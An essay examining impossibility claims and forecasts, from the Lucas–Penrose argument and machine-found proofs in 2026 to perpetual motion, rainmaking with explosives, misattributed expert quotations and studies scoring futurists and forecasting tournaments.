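1. Any machine that proves theorems is equivalent to some formal system F.
2. If F is consistent, it cannot prove its own sentence G.
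3. A human mathematician can see that G is true.
4. Therefore no machine is equivalent to a human mathematician.

Most logicians reject the third step. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam had given the standard reason in 1960. What a mathematician can actually prove is a conditional statement,

if F is consistent, then G,

and F can prove that too. To get from there to G itself, the mathematician also has to know that F is consistent. Gödel showed that F, if it is consistent, cannot prove this about itself, but people often cannot establish it either. For a system as complicated as a brain or a large language model, nobody would know where to begin. Experts can be wrong about much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege, a founder of modern logic, believed his own axioms were consistent until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 with a contradiction.

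Penrose tried to repair the argument by starting from the mathematician's trust in his own reasoning. Suppose the mathematician learns that he is equivalent to F. Since he trusts his reasoning, he concludes that F is sound even with this new fact added as an axiom. He therefore concludes that the Gödel sentence of the enlarged system is true, although that system cannot prove it. But he used only what the enlarged system contains to reach this conclusion, so he cannot be F. The philosopher David Chalmers replied in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995) that the contradiction comes from the mathematician's trust in his own reasoning, and that any reasoner who is certain that all his mathematical beliefs are sound runs into it, whether or not he is a machine.

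Gödel himself concluded more carefully, in a 1951 lecture, that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems that no human mind can ever solve. His theorem does not settle which is true. Alan Turing accepted in 1950, eleven years before Lucas's paper, that any given machine will be unable to answer some questions, but he said nobody had proved that people were free of such limits.

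The theorem is true, but the argument from it fails because it rests on an unproved assumption that mathematicians have an ability machines lack. Even if the argument worked, it would show only that each machine fails to prove certain truths, which may not include any that mathematicians want to prove.

### What machines have proved

Simon and Newell's forecast that a computer would prove an important new theorem came true about sixty years late. Computers had helped with proofs since the 1970s, mostly by checking large numbers of cases that people had set up. By 2025 language models were solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level, but those problems have known answers.

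In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture connected with a question Paul Erdős asked in 1946, about how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that the argument used ideas very similar to some already in print without crediting them. That makes the argument less original than it first looked, though human mathematicians knew of the same literature and had not disproved the conjecture.

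On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of proofs. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count results on 372 of the about 4,000 problems the company had given its model, or roughly 9%. OpenAI presented 63% of the 372 as fully solved. Within four days it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level.

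A much bigger result came later that month. Christopher Sogge had conjectured in 1991 that although a wave can focus very sharply for a moment, its focusing is far milder when averaged over a stretch of time. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, published on 26 October, announced a proof of this local smoothing conjecture in every dimension. People had proved it only in two dimensions. The local smoothing conjecture implies the Kakeya conjecture, about how small a set can be if it contains a unit line segment pointing in every direction, which Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl had proved in three dimensions in 2025. The model's proof depends on a new auxiliary equation, according to 爱范儿's Chinese-language report *王的猜想，被AI一夜通关* (2026). OpenAI obtained the proof on 18 October and had a version that a computer could check the next day.

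The same announcement reported that OpenAI's system had disproved an impossibility claim, the exponential time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi put forward in the late 1990s. It concerns the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to meet a list of conditions, each on three variables. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps. Impagliazzo and Paturi hypothesized that no algorithm can do fundamentally better in the worst case, meaning that the exponent must always grow in proportion to n. Researchers used the hypothesis in hundreds of papers to argue that other problems are hard too. Impagliazzo and Paturi have agreed to help lead the group that is studying the proof. Computer scientists had openly called the claim a hypothesis, so they know which of their results depended on it.

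On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for s greater than 1 is the sum

ζ(s) = 1/1ˢ + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …

and which mathematicians extend to complex numbers. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, every s at which the function equals zero has a real part of exactly ½. One consequence is that the best simple estimate of how many primes lie below x is wrong by at most a constant times √x × log x. As recently as August, Anthropic had reported that Claude tried to prove the hypothesis and failed, but raised the share of zeros known to satisfy it from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%.

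Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, observes that this is probably more Lean than people had written in total. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several checking programs had accepted the proof.

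### What the proofs refute

Anyone who held that a machine could never find a deep new proof was wrong. It is less clear how much help machines still need. Alpöge worked with Claude for months. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how he steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might combine, and how Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. A sceptic could fairly say that this proof needed an expert. The October results are better evidence against the sceptic, since most of the first batch came from a single prompt. But people had posed the problems, often long ago, and none of these cases shows a machine deciding which problems deserve attention.

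The Lucas–Penrose argument survives in the narrow sense that nothing proved in 2026 contradicts it. Lean is a formal system with its own Gödel sentence, and every proof written in it stays within Gödel's limit. The check of the Riemann proof illustrates Putnam's reply. Two of the checking programs come with a formal proof that they can never accept a false theorem, but that proof assumes set theory, so mathematicians trust one system because they already trust another. A machine can reason in the same way. Turing told an audience in 1947 that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". Gödel's theorem does not rule out a machine that makes mistakes and corrects them, and the withdrawn and repaired proofs show that machines can do this.

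Insight can also mean seeing why a theorem is true, and here the sceptics have a better case. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that, according to Alpöge, written versions of his proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to extract the ideas. OpenAI likewise called its October manuscripts "a form of raw research data". If the purpose of mathematics is human understanding, a proof that no person can follow only partly achieves that purpose. But this argument is about what mathematics is for, and it does not show that there are theorems machines cannot prove.

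### Doing the task another way

Nearly all these sceptics assumed that a machine must do the task the way a person does. Bar-Hillel expected a translation program to consult facts that someone had taught it. Dreyfus and Hofstadter thought strong chess would need perception or general intelligence, and the pessimists about Go thought programmers would have to write down a master's judgement. LeConte had made a similar mistake when he took the weight of the heaviest bird as the limit for a flying machine. The sceptics usually described human performance quite well, but their descriptions did not rule out other ways of doing the task. Lucas and Penrose fit the pattern less closely, because their weak premise concerns what mathematicians can do.

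Sceptics can reasonably reply that if chess, Go and translation can be mastered without general understanding, then success at them is poor evidence that a machine has any. Hofstadter overestimated what chess requires, and Deep Blue's victory did not bring machines closer to the rest of human intelligence. John Searle made a similar point about language in a 1980 thought experiment, in which a man answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, without understanding a word. Improvements in machine translation cannot refute Searle, because he was not predicting that machines would translate badly.

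In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, which plays Go better than any human. The program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo. It let KataGo surround a group of stones in a ring and then slowly surrounded the ring, and KataGo did not respond to the danger until it was too late. Good amateurs can learn to beat KataGo in this way, though the attacking program itself loses to ordinary amateurs. Similarly, Kocijan and colleagues concluded that systems could pass Levesque's test without the common sense it was supposed to measure.

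A sceptic who replies that translation turned out not to need understanding can no longer argue that a machine will fail at another task because it doesn't understand, unless separate evidence shows that task is different. The reply was also stronger in 1997, when Deep Blue could only play chess. Claude, which helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, is a general language model that can also translate Bar-Hillel's story.

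## Impossibility claims that held and promised technologies that did not arrive

People remember Newcomb and Bar-Hillel because they were wrong. Scientists who correctly call something impossible get less attention, because nothing happens afterwards.

### The Academy stops reading

On 3 May 1775 the Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris voted to stop examining papers on squaring the circle. It also refused proposals for trisecting the angle and for perpetual motion machines. The paper that prompted the vote came from La Frainaye, a valet to the Duke of Orléans, who put π at 256/81, or about 3.16. He relied on his own rule that the square root of a quantity is an eighth of it. Archimedes had proved about two thousand years earlier that π is less than 3 1/7, or about 3.143, so a reader could reject the result without following the reasoning.

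The Academy had received more than three hundred such papers since 1686, according to Jacob (2005), in *Interdire la quadrature du cercle à l’Académie*. It gave four reasons for refusing any more:

1. James Gregory and Isaac Newton had shown that a more general version of the problem, for any slice of a circle, had no solution.
2. Seventy years of experience had taught the Academy that correcting circle-squarers did not change their minds.
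3. The public wrongly believed that governments had promised a large reward.
4. The obsession was ruining families.

Jacob thinks the last reason is exaggerated, since only about ten of the roughly 150 authors she identified behaved unreasonably. One who did, the Lyon doctor Jacques Mathulon, promised nearly three thousand gold coins to anyone who could refute him. A member of the Academy did, and a court made Mathulon pay.

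The Academy had no proof that squaring the circle was impossible. Johann Heinrich Lambert had recently proved that π is irrational, meaning that it is not a ratio of whole numbers, but geometers can construct some irrational lengths, such as √2. The Academy relied mainly on the long record of failed attempts. Newcomb used the same kind of evidence against the airship in 1901, when he warned against expecting success with "a wonder long sought and never found". People had tried to fly for centuries too, so a record of failure could not show which of the two goals was impossible.

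### The proof of 1882

The proof that finally justified the Academy takes a few steps:

1. A circle of radius 1 has an area of π, so a square of the same area has a side of √π.
2. A straightedge draws lines and a compass draws circles. Where these cross, they give only lengths that one can calculate from earlier lengths by addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square roots.
3. Every such length solves a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. For example, √2 solves x² − 2 = 0. Numbers that solve such equations are called algebraic.
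4. If √π were algebraic, π would be too. In 1882 the German mathematician Ferdinand Lindemann (not Churchill's adviser) proved that it is not.

Lindemann showed that if a is algebraic and not zero, then eᵃ is never algebraic, where e is the base of natural logarithms. It was already known that

e^(iπ) = −1,

where i is the square root of −1. Since −1 is algebraic, iπ cannot be, and since i is algebraic, π cannot be either.

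The proof covers every straightedge-and-compass construction with a finite number of steps. But a wheel of radius 1 that rolls through half a turn travels exactly π, and a compass can then produce √π from that length.

### Wheels that turn by themselves

In the twelfth century the Indian astronomer Bhāskara II proposed a wheel with weights on its rim that would shift as it turned, so that it would never stop. Jenkins (2013) explains in *The mechanical career of Councillor Orffyreus, confidence man* that centuries of failure with such devices led scientists to suspect that nature forbids them. In the late sixteenth century the Flemish engineer Simon Stevin assumed that gravity alone could not drive a perpetual motion machine, and used this to calculate the forces on a weight on a slope. His answer was correct, which supported the assumption better than another failed wheel would have, because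 the assumption had led to a result that people could check.

Some leading scientists still doubted that perpetual motion was impossible. In 1717 and 1718 the ruler of Hesse-Kassel tested a wheel twelve feet across, built by Johann Bessler, who called himself Orffyreus. The room stayed sealed for several weeks, and when officials opened it the wheel was turning rapidly. The philosopher Gottfried Leibniz, who had called gravity-driven perpetual motion absurd, had nevertheless recommended the invention. Willem 's Gravesande, a professor at Leiden, examined the wheel in 1721 and wrote to Newton that no outside power was turning it.

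'S Gravesande also had a theoretical argument for perpetual motion. A body that falls from a height h reaches a speed of

v = √(2gh),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, so a fall of four feet gives only twice the speed of a fall of one foot. He assumed that a body's power to do work is proportional to its speed. If a weight descends four feet in four separate falls of one foot, it then delivers four units of this power. Lifting it back four feet costs only two, which leaves two units to drive a machine.

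'S Gravesande tested the assumption by dropping weights into wax or soft clay and measuring the dents. The results convinced him that the power is proportional to the height of the fall, and so to the square of the speed. Four falls of one foot therefore deliver four units, and lifting the weight back also takes four, so nothing is left over, even before friction. He withdrew his argument in 1722 but went on defending the wheel, whose motion he now attributed to an unknown force. A few years later Orffyreus's maid ran away and revealed that members of the household had been turning the wheel from the next room, but 's Gravesande did not believe her.

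In 1721 John Desaguliers, who was in charge of experiments at the Royal Society in London, published a general argument against perpetual motion machines driven by gravity. A machine driven by gravity gains motion only while its weight as a whole descends. After a full turn every part is back at its original height, so the machine has gained nothing, and friction has slowed it. This applies to any arrangement of weights, including those nobody has thought of.

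In the 1840s physicists extended the principle from weights to heat, electricity and chemical fuel. James Joule used falling weights to stir water and found that the same amount of work always produced the same amount of heat. The resulting law, that energy is never created or destroyed, has survived every test since, from engines to collisions between particles. It rules out any machine that does work without a source of energy, and the second law of thermodynamics rules out an engine that runs only on heat from surroundings at a single temperature.

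Sunlight keeps winds, rivers and living creatures moving, and the Sun is using up its fuel, so their motion is not perpetual. The mathematician Johann Bernoulli had seen them keep moving and thought, reasonably, that some kind of perpetual motion must exist. The clock that James Cox built in London in the 1760s also had an outside source of energy, because changes in air pressure kept it wound.

### Dynamite for rain

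Newcomb's essay also contains an impossibility claim that held. Congress had paid for an expedition to Texas in 1891 to try to make rain with explosives. Newcomb recalled that people ridiculed the scientists who called the attempt absurd, while more cautious men thought it worth a trial. He compared the attempt to setting off dynamite in New York Harbor to make a high tide whenever a large ship had to sail. He argued that rain on a dry field requires a current of moist air from elsewhere, and that bringing one there is like changing the course of the Gulf Stream.

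The quantities involved support the case against making rain with explosions. One centimetre of rain over a square kilometre weighs 10,000 tonnes. When that much vapour condenses, it releases about 2.5 × 10¹³ joules, as much as 6,000 tonnes of TNT. Explosions also warm the air, whereas vapour condenses when air cools. Robert Dyrenforth, who led the rainmaking party, claimed some success, but rain was likely at that season anyway, and another trial at San Antonio the next year failed.

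Newcomb's argument still has a gap similar to the one in Rutherford's calculation about atomic energy. Making rain does not require supplying all the energy if a small trigger can release energy already stored in a cloud. In 1946 Vincent Schaefer of General Electric dropped a few pounds of dry ice into a cloud over Massachusetts, and snow fell from it. The cloud's droplets were still liquid although they were below freezing, and the dry ice made some of them freeze and grow. Seeding needs a suitable cloud and adds only modest amounts of rain or snow. The scientists were right about explosives, but Newcomb's comparison with the tides would have led him to reject seeding too.

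### Any work a man can do

Optimists have made the opposite mistake of expecting technologies too soon. Herbert Simon, whose chess forecast came true thirty years late, wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) that machines would be capable within twenty years "of doing any work a man can do". In 1985, machines could not reliably recognise a cup on a cluttered table. As of December 2026, they can do much desk work, including some that few people can do, but people still do most nursing, plumbing and building.

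Simon's early programs had solved logic problems and puzzles, which people find difficult, so it was natural to expect that machines would soon do easier tasks too. Simon assumed that the remaining tasks would resemble those his programs had already done. In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that tasks people find easy are often harder for machines, and that it is harder to give a machine a one-year-old's skill in seeing and moving than an adult's skill at draughts.

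He was more careful about jobs. He expected employers to keep using people for whatever work they did best relative to machines, even if machines could do all of it, so he did not forecast mass unemployment.

### Too cheap to meter

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told a meeting of science writers that their children would enjoy "electrical energy too cheap to meter". He also predicted the end of famine, much longer lives, and fast, safe air travel. Only the prediction about air travel has largely come true.

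Strauss did not say what would produce the electricity. Defenders of nuclear power have long argued that he meant fusion and could not say so because the Commission's fusion programme was secret. A 1980 article by an industry group supported this by citing his son, a biographer and former staff. Thomas Wellock, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian, argues in the agency's *Too Cheap to Meter* that Strauss meant fission, which powers existing reactors. Wellock found nothing about fusion in Strauss's papers on the speech, and the speech dealt with fission. A few days after the speech, a radio interviewer asked Strauss about the remark and about commercial power from "atomic piles", an old name for reactors. Strauss repeated the forecast and said he hoped to live to see it come true. When he revealed the fusion programme in 1955, he called fusion power a "very" distant prospect.

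Wellock has the better evidence, though the industry is right that it never made the promise. Strauss told his audience that he was speaking for himself, and power companies objected at once. The president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating called the idea a myth, because fuel accounted for only a small part of a customer's bill. If fuel makes up a fifth of the bill, for example, free fuel lowers it by only a fifth, because the customer still pays for the power station, the wires and the staff.

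Strauss's forecast that electricity would be too cheap to meter has failed so far, whether he meant fission or fusion. Fission now supplies roughly a tenth of the world's electricity, and households still pay for it by the meter. Fusion has not supplied any electricity to ordinary customers.

### The radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern neural networks, told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. He thought it was "completely obvious" that machines would do better than radiologists within five years, or ten at most (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*).

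Those ten years have passed, and the United States has about 10% more radiologists than it had at the start of them. It still has a shortage, and radiologists' average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience in 2016, cites a record 1,208 training places in 2025. Training a radiologist takes five or six years after medical school, so if hospitals had stopped taking trainees as soon as Hinton advised it, there would have been no new radiologists after about 2022.

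Hinton was much closer to the truth about reading scans. Knowable Magazine concludes that radiologists now have a "silicon-based colleague" that matches or exceeds their performance. By early 2026 American regulators had cleared about 1,400 medical devices that use AI, three-quarters of them for radiology. In 2025 Hinton said that he had been speaking only about image analysis, and that he expected radiologists to work with AI.

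His advice also assumed that reading images is the whole job. Radiologists also consult other doctors, monitor patients and sometimes carry out procedures. Demand for scans has grown too, partly because AI has made them faster and cheaper, and caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025.

A second reader can help even when the machine is better. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, imagines a program that finds 95% of the nodules on a lung scan while a radiologist finds 90%. If their mistakes are unrelated, the share that both miss is only

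0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, or 0.5%.

Real teams do worse than this, because people come to depend on the program. One study found that even experienced radiologists read mammograms much less accurately after seeing a wrong prediction from an AI.

Radiologists' job security is weak evidence about what machines can do, because Medicare and Medicaid, the main American public insurers, pay for a reading only if a licensed physician makes the final one. That rule would keep physicians employed even if software never made a mistake. Some of the evidence that people cite against Hinton concerns imaging technicians, who operate the scanners but do not interpret the results. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, points to a shortage of 600 such technicians in the San Francisco Bay Area.

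### Telling sound claims from unsound ones

Three questions help separate the impossibility claims that held from those that failed. Has anyone tested the law behind the claim in the range where the machine would work? Does the argument cover every possible means? Does nature already do what the claim rules out?

| Claim | Tested law? | Covers every means? | Example in nature? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
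| Nobody can square the circle | Proved, so no test needed | Yes, with straightedge and compass | No | Held |
| Nobody can build a perpetual motion machine | Yes | Yes | No | Held |
| Explosives cannot bring rain to dry land | Partly | No, only explosives | Rain, but not from explosions | Held |
| No aeroplane can carry a man far (Newcomb) | Yes | No, only enlarged copies of one design | Birds | Failed |
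| No fuel can send a load out of Earth's gravity (Bickerton) | Yes | No, only fuel that makes the whole trip | None known in 1926 | Failed |
| Nobody can learn what stars are made of (Comte) | No law | No, only tests on a sample | No | Failed |
| No machine can translate as well as people (Bar-Hillel) | No law | No, only knowledge entered by hand | Human translators | Failed for much everyday text |

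A well-tested law is not enough to support a claim that a technology is impossible. Newcomb and Bickerton each had such a law, but their arguments covered too few possible methods. The claim about rain also covered few methods, but it was only about explosives and did not rule out other ways of making rain.

A reader can often spot the weakness in an impossibility argument before anyone builds the design it missed, by checking whether the argument depends on how the machine works. Desaguliers's argument required only that the weights return to their starting height. Newcomb assumed that the larger aeroplane would be a copy of the smaller one, as Bell pointed out to him. This check is less useful when the assumption is hard to see, as it was for Comte, who did not think of light as something a chemist could analyse.

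An example in nature shows that a goal is possible, provided the example achieves that same goal. Birds proved that something heavier than air can fly, though LeConte and Newcomb both used them as evidence against flying machines. Bernoulli's rivers had a source of energy, so they were not an example of perpetual motion. The lack of a natural example proves little, since people have flown to the Moon and back and no animal can do so on its own.

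None of this would have corrected the forecasts of Simon, Strauss or Hinton, which were consistent with the laws of nature. People already did all the work that Simon had in mind, which was the best possible evidence that it could be done, but he could not infer from that how long it would take to build a machine to do it.

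## How often such predictions fail when they are counted

People who distrust expert opinion often quote lists of experts' famous mistakes. The same few dozen sayings reappear in books, advertisements and web pages, and some are made up. Even the genuine ones cannot show how often experts are wrong when they call something impossible, because the people who compiled the lists did not count the times experts were right.

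### What Kelvin said about flying

The most quoted prediction of this kind is probably "Heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible", which people attribute to the physicist Lord Kelvin. A University of St Andrews page of his quotations dates it to 1895, but Today in Science History's *Baron William Thomson Kelvin Quotes* lists it as a misquotation with no known authentic source.

The surviving evidence from those years is a letter Kelvin wrote on 8 December 1896 to Baden Baden-Powell, an army officer who experimented with kites, saying that he did not care to join the Aeronautical Society. He had "not the smallest molecule of faith in aerial navigation other than ballooning", and he expected no good results from the trials he had heard of. In the letter he gave no argument for this view and did not call flying machines impossible.

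Kelvin went further on a visit to the United States in 1902. A message-board discussion, *What was the context of Lord Kelvin's infamous statement about flying machines?*, quotes a *New York Times* report of what he told journalists when he landed in April. He said that steerable balloons would never carry passengers from place to place and could never have any commercial value, but a German company was selling airship trips by 1910. About a week after he landed, and 600 days before the Wrights flew, he told an interviewer that no balloon and no aeroplane would ever be practically successful.

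Yet *Life of Lord Kelvin* (Thompson, 1910) reprints a milder remark that newspapers reported from the same trip. Kelvin had no doubt that someone would "some day" invent a flying machine that needed no balloon, but he thought the day when people would soar like birds was "a long way off". A reporter may have garbled one of the answers, or Kelvin may have meant that a machine might fly one day but never be of practical use, which would make the two remarks consistent.

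Kelvin did not say the famous sentence, but he came close. A fair list could include the 1902 interview, as a claim about practical use, and a better-documented mistake. Thompson records that in 1903 Kelvin denied that the breaking up of atoms could explain radioactivity and suggested that radium drew its energy from outside. He dropped the idea of an outside source a year later, and this partial correction may be why people prefer the invented quotation.

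Writers have been careless with Kelvin in other ways. In 1900 he gave a lecture about two "clouds" over the physics of heat and light. Passon, of the University of Wuppertal, found thirteen quotations from it in textbooks and popular science, all of them inaccurate in some way.

### Duell's patents and Watson's five computers

Another favourite is "Everything that can be invented has been invented", supposedly said by Charles Duell, who ran the US Patent Office in 1899. Sass (1989), a retired General Electric librarian, describes his search for the source in *A Patently False Patent Myth*. He had seen the line in full-page magazine advertisements by the company TRW in 1985. He wrote to TRW, which referred him to two books of failed predictions. The later book, from 1984, had copied the line from the earlier one, from 1981, which gave no source.

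Duell's actual report for 1899 contradicts the saying. He noted that the yearly number of patents had grown from 435 in 1837 to 25,527, and he hoped that Congress would improve the patent system. O'Toole (2023) writes in *Anecdote Origin* that many researchers have examined the story and none has found significant evidence for it. The words seem to come from a joke in *Punch's Almanack* for 1899, according to *Everything that can be invented has been invented*, a web page on the history of the phrase. The page also quotes Duell predicting in 1902 that all earlier inventions would look "totally insignificant" beside those of the new century.

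An older version of the story, in which a patent official resigned because there was nothing left to invent, may go back to Henry Ellsworth, who ran the Patent Office in the 1840s. He told Congress in 1843 that the yearly progress of invention seemed to "presage the arrival of that period when human improvement must end". This was a flourish, since elsewhere in the report he named fields in which he expected more patents. When he resigned in 1845, he gave the pressure of private business as his reason. Sass found Ellsworth's sentence quoted without its context in a 1979 magazine article on embarrassing predictions.

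Another probably apocryphal prediction is that of Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, who is supposed to have said in 1943 that there was a world market for about five computers. The story most likely comes from a shareholders' meeting ten years later, at which his son, Thomas Watson Jr., described a sales trip. IBM had taken the plans for one new machine to some twenty possible customers, expecting to sell five, and had come home with orders for eighteen. Five was the sales forecast for one model on one trip, and the company was pleased to have exceeded it.

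Low estimates of the demand for computers were common in 1950. History of Computer Communications' *The Entrance of IBM* cites a *Business Week* report that the prevailing opinion at the time was that eight or ten giant computers would meet everyone's needs. That was a bad forecast of demand, not a claim that building more computers was impossible.

In each of these stories someone turned a limited remark, or a joke, into a flat statement about all inventions or all machines. Someone did the same to Newcomb by attributing the words "utterly impossible" to him. The lists therefore exaggerate how firmly experts spoke, and their readers think people have refuted more impossibility claims than anyone made.

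### Why a list of failures gives no rate

A list of failed impossibility claims doesn't show how often such claims fail, because it leaves out the total number made. Suppose that twenty real claims that failed remain after the false quotations are removed. If scientists made 40 impossibility claims in the period, half of them were wrong, but if they made 400, only 5% were.

Adding some claims that held does not help much if failures are easier to remember. Say that scientists made 1,000 claims, of which 100 failed and 900 held. Writers remember half of the failures, because a working machine makes them embarrassing, but only one in a hundred of the others. A collection drawn from memory then contains

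100 × 0.5 = 50 claims that failed, and
900 × 0.01 = 9 claims that held.

In this collection, 50 of 59 claims (85%) failed, although the true share is 10%. Someone who knew how much more memorable failed claims are than correct ones could adjust the figure for this bias, but nobody has measured that.

The answer would also depend on when the predictions were counted. A working machine can quickly refute a claim of impossibility, but no single event can confirm one unless there is a proof, as there is for squaring the circle. Predictions that aeroplanes were impossible would have counted as correct so far in 1902 but as failures in 1904. For a fixed set of claims, the share that has failed can only rise over time, so a low share among recent claims is little evidence that they will hold up.

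Experts usually call something impossible because someone is trying to do it, as Brunel was when Lardner gave his lecture at Bristol. They don't bother to announce obvious impossibilities that nobody is attempting, such as building a ladder to the Moon. Engineers tend to start projects when the means look nearly good enough, so published claims of impossibility should fail more often than experts' unspoken beliefs about what cannot be done. Cranks also provoke experts into print, which lowers the failure rate. The Paris Academy, for example, correctly turned away three hundred people who claimed to have squared the circle.

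### Scoring the futurists

A better method is to collect everything a person predicted and score all of it. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked a small company called Arb Research to do this for the three most famous science-fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Karnofsky chose them because they had made many predictions about technology but were famous for their stories rather than for correct predictions.

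Arb gathered 475 files of the three men's non-fiction, about a third of what they had written, and found hundreds of predictions in them. Contractors judged whether each prediction had come true and rated its difficulty from 1 (people already knew it) through 3 (speculative but in line with a trend) to 5 (no trend to go on). The project took about eight weeks, and Arb offered readers five dollars for every entry they got it to change.

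Karnofsky looked only at predictions about events at least thirty years away. About half of Asimov's and half of Clarke's had come true, compared with about 35% of Heinlein's. Karnofsky thought Asimov's successes impressive, Clarke's less so, and Heinlein's record bad. He concluded that the track record of such people was "fine", though he admitted that he had no benchmark for this. He also had an interest in the answer, because he had been arguing that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, and critics had asked him how well earlier thinkers had foreseen the future.

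Most of these predictions said that something would happen, so they are only indirect evidence about impossibility claims. A few of Heinlein's were denials, and some of those were right, such as his prediction that nobody would travel through time. Karnofsky gave him little credit for that one because it was obvious. Anyone scoring impossibility claims would have a serious problem with such cases, because a person who denies a hundred absurd things gets a perfect score. A forecaster can also be right by accident. Heinlein predicted in one place that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold, and in another that medicine would conquer it.

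Dan Luu, a software engineer, reached the opposite conclusion in the same year. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid choosing the cases himself. By his count, 7% of the predictions he checked by the inventor Ray Kurzweil had come true, as had 3% of those by the physicist Michio Kaku and 10% of those by the business speaker Patrick Dixon. Others on the list had made predictions that were too vague to score or were mostly about dates still to come.

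Luu thought the futurists failed because they applied one or two big ideas, such as exponential growth, to every subject, knew little about the details, and did not go back to learn from their mistakes. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that people were adding almost half a year to human life expectancy every year, and that within ten years they would be adding more than a year. Life expectancy was actually rising by about 0.2 years a year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up. Luu found that people with inside knowledge of a field did better. Steve Yegge, a programmer who had worked at Amazon and Google, got half of his predictions right. But Luu acknowledged that he had picked the successful forecasters from memory, so that part of his comparison has the same weakness as the popular lists.

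His highest score, 100%, went to the economist Bryan Caplan, who mostly bet against other people's bold predictions. That is a sensible way to win bets, but it does not identify the few bold predictions that will come true.

Much of the gap between Karnofsky and Luu may come from the grading. Admirers of Kurzweil say that 86% of his predictions were right, counting 115 out of 147 as correct and 12 more as "essentially correct". Luu graded the list they cite and got 7%. Karnofsky also mentions two academic studies of other forecasts, one that found 76% of them accurate and another that found 37%, but he could not interpret either figure without knowing how hard the predictions had been.

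Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at Open Philanthropy who studied the subject at length, mainly concluded that the record of past futurists is hard to judge. His impression is that educated people tend to underrate what is feasible, while futurists tend to expect it too early. The familiar cases fit this well, since Newcomb and Bar-Hillel underrated what was feasible and Simon and Strauss expected it too early. But these are the cases everyone remembers, including Muehlhauser, and he did not form his impression by counting.

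### A tournament with probabilities

Forecasts are much easier to score when they state a probability and a date. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected such forecasts from 169 people on 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Some forecasters were experts in these subjects, and others were superforecasters, chosen for their strong record on short-range questions in earlier tournaments. The organisers wanted to know whether people who disagreed could persuade one another, and whether those who forecast the next few years well held particular views about the distant future.

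The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes the results for the 38 questions whose answers were known by 2025. Both groups of forecasters had expected much less progress in AI than happened. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual outcome.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
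| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. On the Olympiad question the two groups score

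(1 − 0.023)² ≈ 0.95 and (1 − 0.086)² ≈ 0.84.

Someone who knew nothing and answered 50% would have scored 0.25. Still, one bad result does not prove that a forecaster is poor, because events with a probability of 2.3% happen about once in 43 times. Four surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence, though not four times as strong, because the same rapid improvement in language models caused all of them.

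The people answering the Olympiad question were asked in which year a machine would win a gold medal, so their mistake was about timing. None of them had said it could never happen. Wilbur Wright made the same kind of mistake in 1901, when he too expected success later than it came.

The same forecasters were far too optimistic about clean energy. The superforecasters' median forecast was that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the experts' was $3.50. It cost $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air to capture 320,000 tonnes that year, and the experts expected 600,000, but the machines captured about 10,000. The experts, who had been closer on AI, were further off on both of these questions. So the forecasters did not underrate technology in general. One possible reason for the difference is that a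 developer can train a better AI model within months, while hydrogen and carbon capture need factories, cheap power and customers. There are too few questions to test this explanation.

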